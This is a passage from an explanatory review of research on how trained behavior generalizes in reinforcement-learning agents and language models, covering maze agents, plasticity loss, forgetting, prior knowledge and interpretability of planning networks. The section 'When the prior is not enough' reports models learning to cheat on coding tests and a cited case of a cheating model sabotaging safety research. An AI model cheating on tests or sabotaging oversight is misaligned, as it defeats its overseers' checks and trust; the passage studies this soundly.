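Part of the difference may come from how many pixels the objects took up. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the largest mazes of the earlier test, the gem and the line took up one to four colored pixels when they were visible at all. An agent can hardly tell a line from a gem in so few pixels, but it can still detect yellow. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square.

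Small objects cannot be the whole explanation, because many agents still followed a color channel in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, where the shapes were visible. The background may also matter, since a black background hid some objects from agents that relied on a single channel. Brown and Young's agents could see black objects, so the floors cannot have been black. On a light floor, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, so a network that learned to detect one would also detect the other.

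The choice of shapes and colors also affects the results. In the fitted model, the strength of each feature in driving generalization was 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which was also the color of the walls. With these values and a starting point of zero, the projection formula puts about two thirds of the goal's value on the cross after training on a red cross, but 56 percent on red after training on a red diamond. A test with only diamonds and bright colors could therefore have led researchers to conclude that color matters more than shape.

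The two studies also used different convolutional networks. Agents therefore seem more likely to prefer whatever their network detects most easily in a given set of pictures than to have a general preference for shape or color.

### When early training gets in the way

Early training can make later learning worse. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues started with an image classifier, where they could control the training data exactly. For the first 1,000 passes through the data, they used either wrong labels that they gradually corrected or only some of the images. The network then trained for another 1,500 passes on the complete, correct data. It ended up almost as accurate as a normally trained network on the training images, but considerably less accurate on new ones.

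A reinforcement-learning agent's experience also changes during ordinary training, as the agent improves. Igl and colleagues therefore periodically replaced the agent's network with a new one trained to imitate it. This improved performance on new levels across six Procgen games. In one of them, Climber, performance on new levels improved even though the training score did not. An agent can thus score well in training and still have damage from earlier training that appears only in new situations.

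In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. After the first 100 steps, they updated the network 100,000 times on those steps alone, then continued training normally. The agent had still not recovered from those early updates after almost a million new steps.

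The researchers acknowledge that no practical training run would do this, but an agent also performed poorly in a milder version, with nine updates per step instead of the usual one. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh random weights, the new agent learned quickly, so the problem must have been in the old network, not the experience. They then reset some or all of the weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience, which raised average scores on a set of movement tasks from 501 to 656.

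Networks trained for a long time can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. An agent trained with PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most units in the network had become inactive. Dohare and colleagues largely solved the problem by continually giving new random weights to a few little-used units and by discouraging large weights.

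Researchers disagree about what causes plasticity loss. Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting to early experience, but according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later work has turned to causes that can be measured inside the network, such as inactive units and growing weights. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise to three simulated movement tasks. Plasticity fell most early in training, and on the two harder tasks resets helped more as the agent's observations became noisier. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, the main problem was the agent's unstable estimates of future reward.

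*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that moving gradually from one task to the next largely prevents the loss of plasticity, and that most earlier experiments used abrupt changes. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn a series of cooperative tasks, found a notably smaller loss of plasticity over more than 10 billion steps. Its developers suspect this was because their network had a separate output layer for each task.

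Brown and Young regard their results as consistent with this research, but blocking doesn't require damage to the network. In their model, an agent learns little about diamonds because following red already gets it to the goal, so it has little more reward to gain. An agent that has lost plasticity fails to learn even when it could gain much more reward. Brown and Young's agents usually recovered quickly when the goal changed, which suggests they could still learn.

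### Forgetting

Besides losing plasticity, which makes new behavior hard to learn, an agent can forget behavior it has already learned. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) show in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* how easily an agent can forget a skill it will need again later in the same task.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall, in that order. The agent could already do the last two tasks. It was then trained on the whole sequence, starting with hammering, so for a long time it never reached the tasks it could already do. Meanwhile, changes to the shared weights made it lose those skills. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final task had dropped to zero. When the agent learned this task again, its solution was different,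 and overall it did no better than an agent trained from scratch.

Wołczyk and colleagues then added rehearsal. During the new training, they also trained the network to keep choosing its old actions in a stored set of old situations. With rehearsal, the robot completed all four parts 80 percent of the time. They also saw forgetting in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that had learned the later rooms lost much of its skill in them while learning the earlier ones.

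Brown and Young's agents kept their old preferences without any rehearsal, but that experiment measured a preference, while this one measured a skill. To show a preference for blue diamonds, an agent has to recognize them and walk to them, and it had practiced walking through mazes throughout training. Pushing an object around a wall takes a long series of precise movements, and a few wrong ones can ruin it. Even when the robot's success rate had fallen to zero, its network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. A rough preference can therefore survive weight changes that destroy a precise skill.

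Pretrained models forget too, though often less. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that these models forget less when trained by reinforcement learning than when trained on examples, because reinforcement learning trains them on their own outputs. But in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues saw severe forgetting when they used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on a series of varied reasoning tasks.

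*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using robots that learned tasks one after another by imitating demonstrations. With rehearsal on 2 percent of the old data, success rates on earlier tasks fell by about 10 to 20 percentage points for large pretrained models and by 40 to 50 for small models trained from scratch. Without rehearsal, the pretrained models also lost most of what they had learned, although a few steps of further training could restore it.

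### Where the effects of a second stage go

In Brown and Young's agents, training on a new goal mostly affects how they respond to objects that share its color or shape. The model's fitted values also show weaker effects between different shapes. Training on diamonds makes agents somewhat more likely to go for circles, and training on rings makes them somewhat more likely to go for hollow diamonds, while training on crosses makes them less likely to go for rings. Diamonds and circles are both solid shapes, and rings and hollow diamonds are both outlines, so the positive effects seem to follow visual resemblance.

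An agent trained on a single object develops preferences among two dozen, including some with colors and shapes it has never seen, so the training generalizes broadly in that respect. But the mazes only test which object the agent walks to, so Brown and Young could not have seen a jump like the one Betley and colleagues saw, from insecure code to unrelated subjects.

In the mazes, the first stage of training limits what the agent can learn in the second. If its old preference already leads it to the new goal, the agent has little reason to learn the new goal's other features. To teach the agent about crosses, a trainer would do better to choose a second goal that shares no feature with the first. Removing the old preference probably requires mazes where the old object appears but brings no reward. In the model, a distractor's features lose value because going to the distractor keeps the agent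 from its goal. But if the old goal never appears again, the features it doesn't share with the new goal keep their value.

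## Experiments that add or remove prior knowledge

The effects of narrow training may spread further in a language model than in Brown and Young's agents because the model has prior knowledge from pretraining, but the two also differ in size, network design and training method. A more direct test is to change what a learner knows before the narrow training and keep everything else as similar as possible.

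### Giving an agent knowledge of words

In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow short commands in a simulated 3D room. In the finding task, a command such as "Find a pillow" named one of two objects, and the agent had to lift it. In the putting task, the agent had to place one of three objects on a bed or a tray. During training, every command followed a fixed template, and each kind of object had only one name. The researchers then tested the agents on instructions typed by people, who used other names and phrasings and misspelled many words.

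All the agents learned to see and move from random weights, but they took in language differently. Some used BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of text, to turn each word into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning. For comparison, the researchers gave otherwise identical agents a fixed list of random numbers for each word. These are the success rates:

| Test | Chance | Random numbers | BERT |
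|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, training commands | 50% | 86% | 93% |
| Finding, human instructions | 50% | 48% | 76% |
| Putting, training commands | 17% | 99% | 99% |
| Putting, human instructions | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Putting, synonyms for both object and place | 17% | 15% | 57% |

The agents with BERT and the agents that represented words with random numbers both mastered the training commands, but only those with BERT did well on new words. With random numbers, "cup" is no closer to "mug" than to "train", so learning to fetch a mug teaches the agent nothing about the word "cup". BERT has already learned from text that the two words are related, so a behavior trained with one word can spread to the other.

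The human instructions test this less cleanly than the synonyms do, because people often used the same word as in training. Training some agents on misspelled commands, in which each letter had a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a neighboring one on the keyboard, also helped. The best agents without text pretraining then followed 70 percent of the human instructions in the finding task and 56 percent in the putting task. The best agents with BERT followed 76 and 70 percent, about as many as people did when given the same instructions.

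When synonyms replaced both nouns, however, no agent without text pretraining did better than chance, while the best agent with BERT succeeded 70 percent of the time. An agent that used only BERT's embeddings of individual words, and not its processing of the whole sentence, scored between these, at 36 percent.

In this experiment, prior knowledge clearly caused broader generalization. The agents could fetch and place objects, as they had been trained to do, when the objects were called by a wider range of names, but they did not learn any new behavior. An agent without text pretraining can also learn connections between words, but only from reward, as the agents in Hill and colleagues' 2019 work did when they learned the word "not".

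### A language model as a judge

Prior knowledge can also stay outside the agent and reach it through the reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with the mouse that learns to run to the corner. They trained an agent for about 50 million steps in mazes where the cheese was always in a region around the top right corner. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, samples of the agent's routes and asked how this training might fail in other settings. In 80 percent of the queries, GPT-4's output identified the correlation between the cheese and its location.

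Following GPT-4's suggestion, the researchers ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They formed 1,800 pairs from the resulting routes and asked GPT-4 which route in each pair was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict GPT-4's choices. It gives each route a total reward, $R_1$ or $R_2$, and the probability that GPT-4 prefers the first route is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

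For example, if the two totals are 2 and 0, the model gives an 88 percent probability that GPT-4 will prefer the first route. The agent then returned to its original mazes for the remaining 25 million steps, with the reward model replacing the game's own reward.

In test mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, this agent did better than an ordinary one for seven sizes of the training region and about equally well for three others. It gained nothing when the cheese had always been exactly in the corner during training. This is probably because the reward model had learned to penalize going to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else, which never happened in those training mazes, so the penalty couldn't correct the agent's habit of going there.

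This is weaker evidence about prior knowledge than the experiment with BERT. GPT-4 compared routes from mazes with the cheese moved, so its feedback also contained information from distinguishing levels, which the ordinary agent never got. The researchers had also told GPT-4 that the cheese was the goal. A simple program that checks whether the mouse reached the cheese might have worked as well, but they did not test one. The idea of moving the cheese did come from GPT-4's own knowledge. GPT-4 could tell whether a route reached the cheese in 77 percent of cases, but it could solve only 10 percent of the mazes itself.

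### Taking knowledge away from people

People can't start from random weights, but researchers can redraw a game so that much of what players know is useless. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They received no instructions about the goal. The researchers made several versions with the same rules and the same shortest path, and 120 people played each one:

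| Change to the picture | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| As with the disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes |
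| All cues about objects hidden at once | 20 minutes |

Players used the familiar pictures to work out what to aim for as well as what to avoid. In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent on a simpler one. The agent used curiosity-based exploration, and the game rewarded it only for finishing. It needed about 4 million actions whether or not the game had familiar pictures. People needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without. Decoys and disguised platforms made no significant difference to the agent either.

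The agent did need nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the inductive bias of its convolutional network, which gives even an agent with random weights one of the assumptions people rely on.

The comparison has limits. In the simpler game with unfamiliar pictures, the agent still needed about 600 times as many actions as people did, so the pictures account for only a small part of the gap. The players also still knew about gravity and arrow keys. In the hardest version of the full game, many people gave up, and the researchers more than doubled the pay to keep them playing. The experiment also measures how quickly people master a new game, not how far training in one situation changes behavior in another.

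Prior knowledge can also lead players to pursue the wrong goal. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a very simple game that showed a robot and a princess. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in parts of the screen that looked empty. A player that moved at random earned almost four times as much. The mouse that runs to the corner learned its proxy goal during training, whereas these people already had theirs when they started playing.

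### Minecraft with and without human play

Researchers have trained agents to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft both with and without examples of human play. Comparing these agents seems like a natural test of how much prior knowledge matters. Minecraft players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. To get a diamond, a player collects wood to make a wooden pickaxe, uses it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and uses that to mine iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes.

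In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) pretrained an agent on Minecraft videos that players had posted online. These videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so the researchers first paid people to play while a program recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. One network learned from these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then labeled about 70,000 hours of online video. The agent, a second network, learned from the labeled video to predict what a player would do next. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

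An agent trained from random weights with the same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably. The agents used a mouse and keyboard as people do, and a player already facing a tree has to attack for 60 actions in a row to get one log. An agent that attacks at random half the time would manage this about once in $2^{60}$ (roughly a quintillion) attempts.

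The pretrained agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces. After further training on videos of the early part of the game, followed by reinforcement learning, it obtained diamonds in almost 20 percent of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent.

The agent also needed to retain its prior knowledge during the new training. Baker and colleagues penalized it for moving too far from the pretrained policy. Without this penalty, it learned to make the first few items and then stopped improving. They think it forgot the later skills while practicing the earlier ones, as Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm did.

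Agents can also learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Their algorithm, Dreamer, starts from random weights. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and practices on the model's predictions as well as learning from the game. Every agent they trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. *Nature* published a later version in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

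The two projects differ in too many ways to show what the human videos were worth:

| | Baker and colleagues | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | About 70,000 hours of video, plus recorded play | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, including the crafting menus | A simpler set of actions, and blocks that are easier to break |
| Practice in the game | About 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
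| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Result | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes | Every agent found a diamond at least once |

Dreamer needed far less practice in the game, but its controls removed much of the difficulty that had stopped the other agent when it started from random weights. The algorithms also differed, and finding a diamond once in 100 million steps is much easier than finding one in every fifth episode. Baker and colleagues' comparison shows that pretraining helped their algorithm with their controls, while Dreamer's result shows that an agent can find a diamond without human data in an easier version of the task.

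Dreamer also learns a great deal about how its world works before it finds its first diamond, even though its network starts with no such knowledge. In tests on 14 other tasks, its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on learning to predict reward.

### Different starting points, same recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), a paper on a later version of the algorithm, allows a cleaner comparison. It reports on several Minecraft agents trained on the same 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agents used mouse and keyboard controls and had no practice in the game itself. The simplest agent started from random weights and learned to imitate the players. Another started from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, and did clearly better, making an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of hour-long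 episodes.

An agent that had first learned to predict the Minecraft recordings was even better at imitation, so knowledge of Minecraft was more useful to it than Gemma's much broader knowledge of text and images. After further practice inside its own predictions, this agent, Dreamer 4, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of episodes and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. None of these agents was trained from scratch in the sense used here, because they all learned from people.

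The researchers also tested how far the world model's knowledge of actions generalizes. They trained it on video from Minecraft's three regions: the Overworld, with its forests and oceans; the lava-filled Nether; and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. They included the players' actions only for the Overworld, then tested how well the model predicted the effects of actions in the other two regions. On two measures of picture quality, it achieved 76 and 80 percent of the improvement that a model gets from having the actions for every region.

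In an earlier run without video of the Nether, the model predicted the Nether poorly. In the later run, what the model learned about actions in one region seems to have spread to the others because it already knew them from video. Pretraining may do the same on a larger scale for a language model, which is also exposed to most subjects long before it is trained on a narrow task. But the earlier model may have predicted poorly simply because it could not generate images of a place it had never seen. The experiment also tests predictions, and a world model can predict well without having a goal.

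### Changing what the prior contains

Most of these experiments compare learners that have some prior knowledge with learners that lack it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) instead changed the content of the prior knowledge and kept the later training the same. They could do this because they pretrained a small language model from random weights on an artificial language, without any human text.

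Each prompt in this language is a series of "steps", each written as a short string of symbols. The domain, which corresponds to the topic of a conversation, determines which steps can occur and which can follow a given step. The task determines which steps the model must give as its answer. Every task has two acceptable answers. In one task, they are the last step of the series and the first. The researchers call one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is more correct or more harmful.

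In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on every combination of domain and task, then trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere. They then retrained it to give the misaligned answer in a single combination and measured how much more often it gave that answer in other domains. They repeated the experiment with different pretraining data, varying the share of misaligned answers from 32.5 to 100 percent.

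For the easiest task, misaligned answers in other domains rose by 15 to 18 percentage points regardless of the pretraining data. For the hardest task, they rose by about 7 points with the fewest misaligned pretraining examples and about 15 points with the most.

A model that learned the misaligned answer better in the retrained domain would also be expected to give it more often elsewhere. To allow for this, the researchers divided the increase in other domains by the increase in the retrained one:

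$$\text{relative spread} = \frac{\text{increase in other domains}}{\text{increase in the retrained domain}}$$

For the hardest task, this ratio rose from 0.20 to 0.37. Given the increases of 7 and 15 points, these ratios imply that the change in the retrained domain itself grew only from about 35 to about 41 points, so most of the difference was in how far the new answer spread.

Another experiment by Askin and colleagues may help explain why the easy task did not respond in the same way. Across six tasks, retraining spread further for those the model had learned well. They suggest that the model handles a well-learned task with the same internal computation in every domain, so a change made in one domain affects them all. If so, a retrained answer to an easy task will spread across domains whatever the pretraining contained, and earlier exposure matters mainly where the model has not yet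 learned to treat the domains alike.

The model had never read about people, so it had no honest or malicious characters to choose between. Narrow retraining still changed its answers in other domains, so some spread across topics doesn't require anything like a persona. The spread was modest, however, because the effect fell sharply when the task differed from the one used in retraining, even between similar domains.

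Askin and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned ordinary language models on harmful answers. For instance, training on bad medical advice affected advice on other topics more than it affected summaries of medical texts. In these models, though, harmful behavior also appeared in tasks quite unlike the training task.

The artificial model also learned by predicting symbols, without reward. In a similar test for a game-playing agent, researchers would vary which behaviors occurred together in its early experience, then retrain one behavior and check whether the others changed.

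### When the prior is not enough

Pretraining a large language model several times on different data is too expensive for most researchers, but they can check whether a model's state before fine-tuning predicts what happens afterward. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on narrow sets of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, and scored the models' answers to hundreds of unrelated questions.

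The network's internal activity while it read a question, recorded before fine-tuning, accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how harmful the later answers were. The prior therefore has some influence on where misalignment appears, but it doesn't fully determine it, because Zhang and colleagues found that different narrow datasets produced different patterns of harmful answers in the same model.

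A prior that allows broad misalignment may also have little effect, depending on the method of later training. In 2026 Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two large open-weight language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often on new tasks, especially software tasks with an obvious score.

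The effect did not generalize much further. On six tests of broader misbehavior, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, the models scored close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed even before the training. Tests of their character also found no significant change. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke emergent misalignment by telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was completely unacceptable. The model soon went back to cheating but still did not become broadly misaligned.

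Yet the same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on written examples of bad behavior, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. The models started with the same pretrained knowledge in both cases, so this knowledge cannot be sufficient for emergent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition.

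They give several reasons for caution. Nearly all their training tasks involved software, and longer or better-tuned training might have had broader effects. Anthropic's experiments, in which a model that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, had the opposite result. In some of those experiments, the model first read documents about the cheats, which could have led it to associate cheating with a bad character before it learned to cheat. But Anthropic also saw broad misalignment without the documents, so they cannot be the full explanation.

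Narrow results are also common when developers try to teach a model good behavior. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude's large pretrained prior, which includes many examples of good character, evidently does not guarantee that a trained trait will generalize to new contexts.

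*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a case in which the effects of training did spread. Working with older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave itself. Its rate of misbehavior on one test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

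When the researchers instead trained a model on cases like those in the test, it improved on that test but not on separate audits of its behavior. This is surprising if we expect training to generalize most to similar situations, as it usually does in agents trained from scratch. One possible explanation is that the advice and the documents included reasons for good behavior, which the model could connect with much of what it already knew, while it could handle the test cases by learning the right response to one kind of scene. The trainers of a maze agent that starts with random weights can only show it more mazes, because it has no such knowledge to connect reasons with.

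## Inspection of trained networks: is there a goal that can be switched?

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but every input produces its own activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In language models, researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $v$ is the direction for a trait, they can replace $h$ with

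$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and see how the model behaves as they raise or lower $\alpha$. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found such directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions produces the corresponding behavior, and training data or instructions can also move a model along it. Lu and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, found an "Assistant Axis" that exists even before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. Pushing a finished assistant the other way along this axis can make it appear to forget that it is an AI.

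A trait direction in a language model affects many kinds of answers at once. The one for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A close counterpart in an agent trained from scratch would be something inside the network that changes what the agent pursues in many situations. So far, researchers who have looked inside maze and puzzle agents have mostly found activations with a more limited role, tracking where objects are and which moves come next.

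### A maze network that tracks cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was outside that region, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

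The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71 percent of them, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the corner or to the decision square. A statistical model that used three such distances predicted the outcome correctly 82 percent of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which an efficient maze solver would have no reason to consider if it knew the number of steps. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent pursues several goals depending on context, and that it is more attracted to cheese that is visibly close.

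About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers looked through them by eye and found 11 with high activations wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations in one maze with those from another. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in different places. The channels therefore seem to affect behavior mainly, though not entirely, by encoding where the cheese is.

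Averaging over every square in the maze gave weaker results. Action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the cheese was in a random location and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same location. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. An average can hide a large change at one important junction, but the researchers acknowledge they would have expected a clearer difference if the channels tracked only the cheese.

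### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then edited the network's activations by hand. They picked a square in the maze and set the matching activation in one of the cheese channels to 5.5. Changing this one number, out of 32,768 at that layer, was often enough to make the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the chosen part of the maze.

To measure how far they could redirect the agent, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. For a square whose shortest path from the start takes $t$ steps, they calculated

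$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at each step. The result is a kind of average probability per step, so it doesn't automatically shrink as paths get longer. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. This is less control than it may sound. An agent that makes each correct move with a probability of 0.65 has only about a 1 percent chance of completing a ten-step path without a mistake, although it can still turn around and get there later.

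The edits worked best for squares near the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top right corner, and became less effective farther from it. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Real cheese attracted the mouse more reliably than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

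Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. A more cautious interpretation is that they represent the location of an object, and that the edit makes the network respond as if there were cheese on an empty square without changing its tendency to go to cheese.

Another of their experiments fits this interpretation. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented a general desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is.

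The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version of it in which the path reached farther up. This vector is closer to a general motive, because adding it drew the mouse towards the top right and often worked in other mazes too. But subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner so, like the first vector, it could not both strengthen and weaken a goal.

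### An actor and a critic that disagree

PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agents, trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate how much reward will follow. During training, the critic's estimates help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the actor can choose actions without them.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The researchers also calculated which parts of the image most affected the estimates there, and the end wall affected them at least as much as the coin did.

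In the test with the permeable wall, the agent always kept going, although the critic alone would lead one to expect it to run to the wall and stay there. The actor and critic therefore do not seem to share one internal goal. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two had learned different proxies: the actor moves right, while the critic values being at the wall.

The actor could still have its own goal, such as getting as far right as possible. The critic is trained to predict reward, and during training the reward always came at the wall, so a high estimate there was a good prediction whatever the actor's goal was. The result does mean that researchers cannot infer an agent's goal from its value estimates alone.

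### Plans in a box-pushing game

An agent that only moves right has little need to plan, but Sokoban, a puzzle game, is hard to solve without planning. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays the game well. It has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Its training includes no planning algorithm and no model of the game, but it solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

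Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They decided in advance that a plan might consist of two directions for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict these directions from the network's activations at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the picture of the level, so the network must have computed much of the information itself.

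The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually form paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Sometimes the agent starts on an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one, or changes which target a box will go to. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later behavior more accurately.

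Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. Depending on the layer edited, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of the first set of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent of the second. Random edits of similar size worked in at most about a third of levels. Both routes led to the same place, so the edits changed the route but not the destination.

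### Can the target be changed separately?

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult levels that nobody had designed for the experiment. Their probe for box directions could predict over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also trained probes to predict which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next. They then edited the activations to change each probe's prediction and checked whether the agent's behavior changed to match:

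| What the edit changed | Average success | Success in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box directions, the best-case figure includes every case where the researchers could make the box go in at least one of the three other directions. The average is lower partly because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would obviously get a box stuck.

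The researchers could therefore often change a box's path but rarely the agent's next target, possibly because the target probe was less accurate. It scored 54 on a 100-point scale of predictive accuracy, compared with 86 for box directions, so it may not have identified the right activations to edit. Alternatively, the network may have no separate setting for the next target, and the choice could follow from which path the network completes.

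Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provide some support for the second explanation by working out much of how the network builds its paths. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 hold parts of the plan, often with separate channels for each direction. The network's weights start short paths at boxes and targets and extend them square by square. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads to a dead end. If two paths for the same box compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

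The researchers checked this account by editing the channels for box and agent movement, which changed the next move as intended 88 percent of the time. They also erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels the network solved fell by 58 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11 percent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it could solve a 40-by-40 level once the researchers strengthened the weights that extend paths. They found the same main features in four more networks trained with different seeds.

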